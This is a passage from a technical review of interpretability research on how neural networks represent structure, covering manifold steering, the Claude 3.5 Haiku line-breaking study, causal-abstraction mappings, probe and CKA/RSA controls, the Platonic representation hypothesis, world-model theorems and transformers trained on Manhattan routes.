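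To steer the model from one day to another, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 points along a path between the two days' average activations and replaced the model's activation with each point. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day.

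The comparison between the two paths wasn't entirely fair. Steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only the 64 selected components. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the information that straight-line steering erased.

We would also expect ordered answers along the curve even if its shape didn't matter. The curve passes exactly through the average for each day, so a model that treated every average as a separate entry in a look-up table would still answer "Tuesday" near Tuesday's average. We could draw a curve in calendar order through seven random vectors and get the days in the right order. So for each day's average, the experiment is much like an interchange intervention. It also provides evidence about the points between the averages, where the answers changed smoothly.

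A reverse test avoids the unfair comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues picked a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce those answers. The search started from a straight line and changed only 32 components. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For days, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these paths, compared with 42% for a straight line. The figures were similar for months and letters, but for ages they were only 47% and 24%. This is reasonable evidence that the model's normal answers come from the curve, although a search for activations that give Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in turn would probably pass near the average activations for those days anyway.

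Another experiment tested two-dimensional structures. The prompts were long lists of unrelated words, generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid with a word at each position. The average activations for the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Distances along the sheet correlated with distances in behaviour at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving the activation in one direction on the sheet changed the row of the predicted word but hardly changed its column. The words had no such relations in the training data, so the model must have built this arrangement from the prompt.

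In a model trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, the correlation was 0.99 for steering along the curve and 0.06 for steering in a straight line. But the researchers calculated "behaviour" from the distances between activations, so a close match was partly built in. The images are more convincing. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car or put it in an ambiguous position.

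### A model that compares two curves

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, compares positions on two curves when it decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is either "tin" or "aluminum". The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. It receives tokens rather than an image of the text, so it can't see how long the lines are.

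A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count (R² = 0.985). But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions greatly harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

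The model represents the line width on a similar curve at the tokens for earlier line breaks. To compare the two, it uses attention heads, which bring information from one position in a text to another. A head multiplies the activation at the current position by one matrix and the activations at earlier positions by another. It then attends most to the earlier positions whose results have the largest dot products with the current position's result.

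We can see how this makes a comparison possible if we put the counts and widths on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees and a width of 50 at 100. If the head turns all counts by 10 degrees, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 75 with a width of 80. The head can therefore use one rotation to detect that five characters remain, whatever the width. It couldn't do this if counts and widths were single numbers on a line, since it could only multiply them. With a width of 50, counts of 45, 50 and 55 would give products of 2,250, 2,500 and 2,750, which keep rising past the limit.

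This is close to what Gurnee and colleagues found. They trained probes for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions. Before the head's matrices were applied, the directions were most similar when count and width were equal, but the cosine was never above about 0.25. After they were applied, the cosine rose to almost 1, and the best match was between a width and a slightly smaller count. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

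Several heads use different offsets because one head can't distinguish every distance. One head, for instance, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Using this boundary on real text, Gurnee and colleagues ranked a place with a line break above one without it 91% of the time.

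Unlike swapping or steering, this shows that a component responds to a relation between two states, as Shea and Artiga's stricter conditions require. It also suggests that the curves must have matching shapes, because the head applies the same matrices to every count and width. If the shapes differed, the head might line the curves up correctly for short lines but not for long ones. Cowley and colleagues cite the line-length study as an example of a model aligning distant representations. They also found matches between water words and temperatures, which suggests that similar arrangements may be common, whether or not models use them.

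A further test would be to change the shape of the curve and see whether the model gets better or worse. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the model to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. This reduced the model's average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. The result appears to be strong evidence that a more accurate curve makes the model more accurate.

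But when they copied only the improved positions on the helix into the original model, its error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other changes that the training caused. The result was similar for questions about months. Training the model's circular representations of numbers raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly better than training on the answers, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Todd and colleagues say their results support the earlier accounts of how these representations work. The copying experiments weaken that support, since they suggest that sharpening the shape alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

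### The non-linear representation dilemma

Gurnee and colleagues had a head's own matrices to examine. In distributed alignment search, researchers choose φ themselves, and Sutter and colleagues argue that this makes causal abstraction trivial unless they restrict the choice. They prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, for interventions that swap in values from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

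- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

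Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable. They show, for instance, that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding. They accept that the third may fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The three-number example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Each input produces a distinct activation, so an unrestricted φ can in effect recover x, y and z, compute any variable we want, and put it in our chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of φ can map to an activation from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. A network that adds x and y first would then pass the test for an algorithm that adds y and z first. An unrestricted φ can copy the pattern of any suitable algorithm onto the network, just as Newman could copy the pattern of a ring onto any four people.

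The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task. For those, Sutter and colleagues rely on experiments. In one, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. When φ was a rotation, the intermediate comparisons were harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a flexible, non-linear φ, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It was over 80% even in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

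They also used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The most flexible φ gave near-perfect accuracy for the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia throughout its training, including at the start, when its weights were random. Pythia models too small to learn the task also matched the algorithm perfectly before training, though less well afterwards.

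The flexible φ failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors, with accuracy staying near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of φ, because the activations seemed to contain the vector. The experiments show that a high score can come from φ rather than the network, but they don't show that researchers can match every network to every algorithm in practice.

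### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps gave near-perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. This is what we would expect if linear maps find something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer itself. The restriction would also exclude representations that really are non-linear, like the concentric layers in GRUs.

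Wurgaft and colleagues suggest a different restriction, that variables should correspond to positions along a curve or surface fitted to a model's normal activations. Researchers fit the curve before they look at the effects of interventions, so they can't adjust it to produce the right answers. The restriction also allows curved representations. But researchers need to know the domain well enough to fit the curve, and the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues concern concepts such as days that appear directly in the output. They haven't yet shown that the approach works for intermediate variables, like S in the three-number example, where causal abstraction is most useful.

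Another reply is to demand that φ work for new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, which is a good reason to distrust the original match. However, the new inputs have to differ in the right way, because in their main experiments φ generalised to unseen sentences even for networks with random weights. In the three-number example, we could fit φ on numbers up to 50 and test it on larger ones.

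Testing on new inputs rules out a φ that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to do the addition itself. To check for this, we could use an equally flexible φ to search for the same algorithm in a copy of the network with random weights. If both networks score 100%, as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model did before and after training, the score is no evidence of what the trained network has learned. If only the trained network scores highly, φ alone can't explain the result.

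## Whether a match found in a high-dimensional space is evidence

An unrestricted φ can match almost any algorithm to a network, and restricting φ to affine maps doesn't always help. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and we have one activation vector for each month. Some affine map sends these 12 vectors to evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Others place them on a straight line, or on the circle in alphabetical order. All of these maps fit perfectly, and maps that fit equally well exist for 12 vectors of random numbers.

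Someone who thinks that order, distance or direction matters will want to treat a match as a discovery about the network, while someone who counts only the relations that the network uses can ignore the match until an intervention confirms it. But researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking for a match, so both sides need to know how easily one can arise by chance.

### Mappings that fit anything

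An affine map from a d-dimensional space has d weights and a shift to adjust for each output coordinate, and each item adds one equation per coordinate. The map can therefore fit up to d + 1 items exactly, whatever their targets, if the items are in general position. General position means that the items don't all lie in a space of lower dimension than their number requires, as three points on a line do.

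For example, suppose the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for 50, 1 and 100 °C. The formula 50 − 49x + 50y gives exactly these values, and different coefficients would fit any other three temperatures. For a fourth vector at (1, 1), the formula gives 51 °C, which may be wrong. The first real test of such a formula is therefore the fourth item in two dimensions and the 4,098th in 4,096 dimensions.

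We can test the map sooner by leaving items out of the fitting. For example, we could fit the circle on every month except June, then predict June's position. If the month vectors were random and nearly at right angles, we could learn almost nothing about June from the other 11, and the simplest fit would put it near the centre of the circle. If the network arranges the months in a circle, June should land between May and July.

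We have to leave every text about June out of the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise June and recall the position we gave it, which would work equally well if we had put the months in alphabetical order. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this kind of memorising. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random label, which the word keeps in the test sentences. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% would be weak evidence that the representation encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that flexible probes were often much less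 selective than linear ones with similar accuracy.

A selective probe can still find something that the network doesn't use. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where properties such as tense didn't help. Probes could still read those properties from the networks. This is unsurprising, because the word vectors that a network starts from may already distinguish "walks" from "walked", and removing the difference wouldn't particularly help with the task.

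### Distances and dot products in many dimensions

RSA avoids these problems because it doesn't fit a map. But it relies on distances or cosines, which can mislead us in other ways when there are thousands of dimensions.

Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. About 95% are between −0.03 and 0.03, so if the vectors have length 1, most distances between them are between 1.39 and 1.44. A ranking treats the difference between 1.41 and 1.42 just like the difference between 0.2 and 1.4. If most of the items have little to do with one another, a rank correlation will depend mainly on tiny differences, which noise or a slight shared bias can reorder.

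A few large coordinates can cause the opposite problem by making unrelated vectors look alike. Suppose one entry is 200 in every vector and the other 4,095 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The cosine between two unrelated words is then about 40,000/44,095, or 0.91. Now suppose the large entry is 200 for words that start a sentence and 100 for all others. Two words that start sentences still have a cosine of about 0.91, while two words from elsewhere have about 0.71. Ranking pairs by cosine then mostly reflects the words' positions, even though only one of the 4,096 entries depends on position. Subtracting the average vector or rescaling each unit can reduce this effect, but different corrections can give different rankings.

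Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to RSA, compares dot products. We subtract each network's average vector from its other vectors, then compute the dot product for every pair of items, including each item with itself. With n items, this gives two n × n tables, K and L. CKA is the cosine between them, treating each table as one long list:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²).

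Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. It is never negative, so wrong pairings score above 0 on average. In the extreme case, all the vectors in each network have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Each network's table of similarities between items then has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, so CKA is 1 however we pair the items.

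*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA score for shuffled pairings as √(pq)/(n − 1), where n is the number of vectors from each network and p and q are the two networks' effective numbers of dimensions. The effective number is close to 1 if the vectors vary mostly along one line and higher if they vary in many directions. For two sets of 1,024 vectors made of independent random numbers, the formula gives an expected CKA of about 0.43 if the vectors have 768 entries and about 0.80 if they have 4,096. Activations vary less evenly than random numbers, so the chance score is usually lower, but a wider model can appear to match better just because it is wider. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and averages 0 for shuffled pairings.

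Depth can also raise the best score expected by chance. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this favours deeper models. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers between them, while a 32-layer and a 24-layer network have 768. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 768 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller.

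### Real matches with ordinary causes

A similarity score can exceed chance for reasons other than the relation we care about. A network with random weights already gives similar vectors to similar inputs. "Icy water" and "cold water" share a word, and "101" and "102" share two digits, so their vectors may be close before any training. Similarity scores, like causal mappings, therefore need an untrained network as a baseline. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed using regression to remove the effect of input similarity from RSA and CKA.

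Two networks can also get a high RSA score just because they group the items the same way. Suppose we compare six animals and six tools, and in both networks every distance within a group is shorter than every distance between groups, but the distances are otherwise unrelated. There are 66 distances, 30 within groups and 36 between groups. They form 2,145 pairs, of which 1,080 contain one distance of each kind. Both networks order all 1,080 of these pairs the same way, and they order about half of the remaining pairs the same way by chance. Kendall's τ is therefore about 1,080/2,145, or 0.50.

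Shuffling all 12 labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because most shuffles would mix animals with tools and score much lower. To test whether the networks share any structure beyond the split between animals and tools, we have to shuffle labels only within each group. The average score under the right null can also be well above 0. It was 0.31 for the shuffled pairings in Cowley and colleagues' study.

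### Superposition

A match can also be weaker than it should be because a layer stores several features in the same space. In superposition, as Klindt and colleagues describe it, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' vectors then can't all be at right angles, so each feature can change the apparent value of others.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It stores a temperature in °C as a multiple of (1, 0), and adds 80 times (−0.5, 0.87) if the text is about cooking. In a cooking text, 50 °C becomes (10, 69.6). In any other text, 15 °C becomes (15, 0). If we read the temperature from the first coordinate, 50 °C gets a lower reading than 15 °C. If the layer represented only temperature and cooking, we could choose weights that ignore cooking. But no weights can read the temperature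 while ignoring both other features, because the vectors for those two features span the plane.

Superposition works best when few features are present at once, because this avoids most of the interference between them. Averaging over many texts also helps, but only if the other features vary independently of the one we care about. If texts about hot water are more often about cooking, averaging will leave a bias from cooking. Two networks with the same features can also have different distances because their features overlap differently, so a low RSA score doesn't show that a relation is missing.

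Sparse coding, which sparse autoencoders perform, is meant to undo superposition. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Faruqui and colleagues tested this on word vectors. People saw several words that scored highly on one dimension and one word that didn't, and tried to pick out the odd one. They were right 57% of the time for the original dimensions and 71% for the sparse ones. This is evidence that the sparse dimensions are easier to understand, but not that distances along them are correct. Sparse coding is also a fitted mapping, so it needs the same controls as a probe. It can also separate things whose relations we want to compare. Cowley and colleagues found that "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 most active sparse features, even though the two domains had similar arrangements.

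### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses matches between networks to argue that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways. It hypothesizes that they are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality.

They had a theoretical reason to expect this. As the blog post *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains, some training methods make the dot product of two vectors approximate the pointwise mutual information of the things they represent, plus a constant:

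PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))).

If beaches appear in 10% of scenes, waves in 10%, and both together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/(0.10 × 0.10) = 5. It would be 1 if they appeared independently. If images and captions each recorded everything about a scene, beaches and waves would occur together equally often in both, and an image model and a text model would learn the same dot products. This condition is hard to meet because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

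Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the 10 images with the nearest vectors in a vision model, and for its caption, the 10 captions with the nearest vectors in a language model. If 3 image–caption pairs appear in both lists, the score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs. Scores tended to be higher for more capable language models.

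These scores were well above chance but low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, which means they shared an average of 1.35 of the 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

### Local neighbourhoods or global shape

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models, using permutation nulls to correct for width and depth. For each shuffle, they recomputed the best score over all layers. They took the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold c and converted each real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to 0 if s was below c. This correction can change which of two pairs scores higher. For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.29.

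This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

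But nearest-neighbour comparisons differ from CKA in two ways. They are local rather than global, and they depend only on *which* items are close, not on *how* close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. It counts how many links two models' trees share, ignoring the links' lengths. For our four temperatures, the tree is the chain 1–15–50–100 both in Celsius and after taking logarithms, so all three links match, whereas the nearest neighbours match for only two of the four temperatures.

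The overlap of the trees was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs of models, and tended to grow with capability. You and colleagues then also required the lengths of the shared links to agree. As they made this requirement stricter, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened, for both the trees and the nearest neighbours. Any stricter requirement would lower the scores, so the flatter trend is more informative. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

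However, the tree partly reflects local structure because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. They found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but it was unclear whether this overlap grows with model size.

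Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction for depth. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance score of 0.10, and another has 0.45 and 0.40. The correction compares the best real score, 0.50 from the first pair, with the best shuffled score, about 0.40 from the second, and gives a corrected score of 0.17. If we had chosen the first pair in advance, the corrected score would have been 0.44. A family of models can therefore lose its trend between size and CKA because its larger models contain some layers with high chance scores. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models, using the best score over layers.

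| Family | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. Debiased CKA also kept its trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. That seems right, though the evidence is thin. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and the LLaMA-1 trend also reversed, unexpectedly, when they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the best score.

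The nearest-neighbour trend isn't secure either, because it depends on how the activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activations. With this cap, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models matched the vision models better, and the rank correlation between model size and match was 0.84 for nearest neighbours and 0.70 for CKA. When Shi and colleagues dropped the cap and only scaled each vector to length 1, the correlations became −0.92 and −1.00. A few large coordinates could explain a reversal like this, and neither procedure is obviously right.

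### What happens with more images

Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set of images and captions in which the models could find neighbours. In a set of 1,024, the nearest images to a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles, and a language model's nearest captions will probably describe the same ones. In a set of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million, the overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62, so agreement was still possible in the larger set.

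The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that at least part of the fall comes from using a finer test, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. Similarly, among a million items, the trend with capability disappeared for 10 neighbours and returned for the nearest 1%. Shi and colleagues agree with Koepke and colleagues, however, that the "local" neighbourhoods in the original test's set of 1,024 are fairly coarse categories.

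Koepke and colleagues also compared distances, using ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes such as breeds of dog. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% as high as agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high on RSA. The three strongest directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only these directions and 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions were consistent within each model, so they weren't just noise. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

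These models don't match closely even if only the ranking of their distances has to agree. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models rank distances the same way but stretch the scale differently, by predicting one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any increasing function explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than allowing a straight-line formula.

The claim that better language models match vision models more closely has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues extended the original trend to recent models, measuring capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend predicted how closely these models match vision models less accurately than guessing the average would have. It partly held when they measured capability by how well the models predict text.

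There is still good evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories more than chance would predict, but this agreement falls well short of a shared model of reality. Since a match alone doesn't show what activations represent, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that defenders of the hypothesis would need to analyse how systems use their representations in tasks. Even perfect agreement between two models could come from a bias in the photographs that people take and describe.

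### Controls that make a match informative

Suppose someone reports that a language model arranges the months in a circle. How surprising this is depends on how many arrangements they could have found. Twelve items have 11!/2, or almost 20 million, different circular orders, if we ignore the starting point and direction. If they looked at 100 planes in each of 32 layers, and the vectors were random, the chance of finding the calendar order in at least one of these 3,200 planes would be about 1 in 6,000. The days of the week have only 360 circular orders, so we'd expect the same search to find the right one about nine times. Researchers should therefore choose the layer, the plane and the treatment of large coordinates in advance, or repeat the whole search for each shuffled order.

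They should also test weaker explanations. A model that only grouped the months by season and put the seasons in order would get the exact calendar order once in 6⁴ = 1,296 random arrangements within the seasons. Shuffling the months only within seasons tests whether the model also represents their order within each season. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, and on a table of how often the months occur near other words, would show how much of the circle comes from the input or from simple word statistics.

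If the claim depends on a fitted map, the map has to predict months that the researcher left out of the fit. If it depends on a similarity score, we need an upper limit as well as a chance level, as Koepke and colleagues had when they compared vision models with one another. The similarity between two copies of the model trained from different random starting points could serve as that limit. A score of 0.5 is impressive if the copies reach only 0.55 with each other, but much less so if they reach 0.95. The researcher should then repeat the analysis, without changing any of these choices, on a model that wasn't used to make them.

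## Whether a successful system must share the structure of its domain

A model might arrange the months in a circle because no other arrangement would let it answer questions about them, or it might just have happened to learn that one. If success requires shared structure, we can infer a match from a system's success before we look at its activations. Otherwise, we have to look for each match separately, because a system may succeed without one.

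Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more informative result. It points out that the 1970 theorem only shows that, under strong assumptions, the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, so a device that responds to every state with the same action would also count as a model.

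### Agents that can reach many goals

Their theorem concerns an agent in an environment with finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or choices between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

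The theorem says that we can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of our estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, our estimate of this probability is within 0.07 of the true value. The bound is the same for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) if it can handle goals of depth 901.

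In the proof, we offer the agent bets. We ask it to press the button 100 times and to choose, with its first action, between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It should switch near k = 30, from which we can infer that the probability is about 0.3. An agent that behaved as if the probability were 0.5 would still choose "more than k" when k = 40. It would then succeed only about 1% of the time, which would violate the assumption about its success.

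"Contains" therefore means that an outsider can recover the probabilities from the agent's policy, the rule that determines its choices. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorem holds for any internal design, including a table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Such a table would meet the theorem's conditions even if no relation among its entries matched the environment, so the theorem doesn't establish a structural correspondence in Shea's sense.

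The theorem also doesn't cover every successful system. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals it must reach in one step. An agent can also succeed at longer goals without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent needs causal knowledge if it has to adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment. So the relations a system must capture depend on what it has to do.

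In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to bet on "at most k" or "more than k" wins half the time whatever the probabilities are. It always does at least half as well as the best agent while knowing nothing. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proves a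 related result for agents that see only part of the state, if we can restart the environment.

To show that an agent also has the structure inside, we would have to find a relation among its activations that matches the probabilities, and then change it. If changing the relation for the button from 0.3 to 0.5 made the agent switch bets near 50 instead of 30, without affecting its other choices, that would be strong evidence that the agent uses the relation.

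### Machines with the same behaviour

We can also ask whether all systems that behave the same way share some structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies this question for transducers, which are machines with hidden states that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. For example, a transducer might output 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and switch states whenever the input is "continue". Starting in A, it outputs 010101… for as long as we enter "continue".

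A machine that cycles through four states, A, B, C and D, behaves exactly like a two-state machine if C works like A and D works like B. A homomorphism from the larger machine to the smaller one merges C with A and D with B. An approximate homomorphism allows the two machines' probabilities for the next output and state to differ slightly. For instance, if the larger machine outputs 0 with probability 0.50 and the smaller one with probability 0.52, the error is 0.02.

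Cifuentes proves that standard transducers with the same behaviour do not always reduce to a single core machine in this way. For one simple behaviour, no machine that produces it is a core for all the others, even if we allow any error below the maximum of 1. This remains true if we let the machines' behaviour differ slightly.

The result is different for linear transducers, whose state is a vector. Each input-output pair has a matrix that updates the vector, and a weighted sum of the final vector's entries gives the probability of the whole output sequence. Two linear transducers with the same behaviour are identical up to an invertible linear map if both are minimal, meaning that they use as few dimensions as possible. Cifuentes shows that if the behaviour of one minimal machine is within ε of another's, a linear map takes the first machine to the second with an error of at most 2Γε, where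 Γ depends only on the second machine's behaviour.

This holds only if ε is small enough and the behaviour has finite rank. To find the rank, we make a table with a row for every past and a column for every future, and fill each cell with the probability of that past followed by that future. The rank is finite if every row is a weighted sum of the same finite set of rows. For the machine that outputs 010101…, two rows are enough.

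Cifuentes also considers predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the past inputs and outputs provide. They share a core only if their predictions are close after every possible history, however unlikely. Otherwise, two transducers could make very different predictions after an event that almost never happens, and so need very different states for it.

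The positive result supports a match only in straight lines and parallels, not in distances. It also applies to neural networks only if they contain minimal linear transducers, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found one. He suggests generating data from a known linear transducer, training networks on that data and looking for the transducer in their activations. Finding it in all networks trained from different random starting points would support convergence. If the networks predicted the data equally well but had no linear map between them, the theorem would be irrelevant to networks like these.

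### Routes through Manhattan

The best-known evidence that a successful model can lack its domain's structure comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and then directions such as "north" and "east". The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides. One training set used the shortest routes, another randomly varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

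The models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, but this test can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same directions after both. Compression precision measures how well it does this. If two routes lead to different places, some directions should be possible after one but not after the other, and distinction recall measures how many of these differences the model captures. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones to force detours.

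| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with variation | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The low distinction recall in the first two rows comes partly from the training. A model trained only on short routes gives little probability to turns that lead away from the destination, so it would miss some legal continuations even if it had a perfect map. Training on short routes doesn't explain the low compression precision, because the best way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

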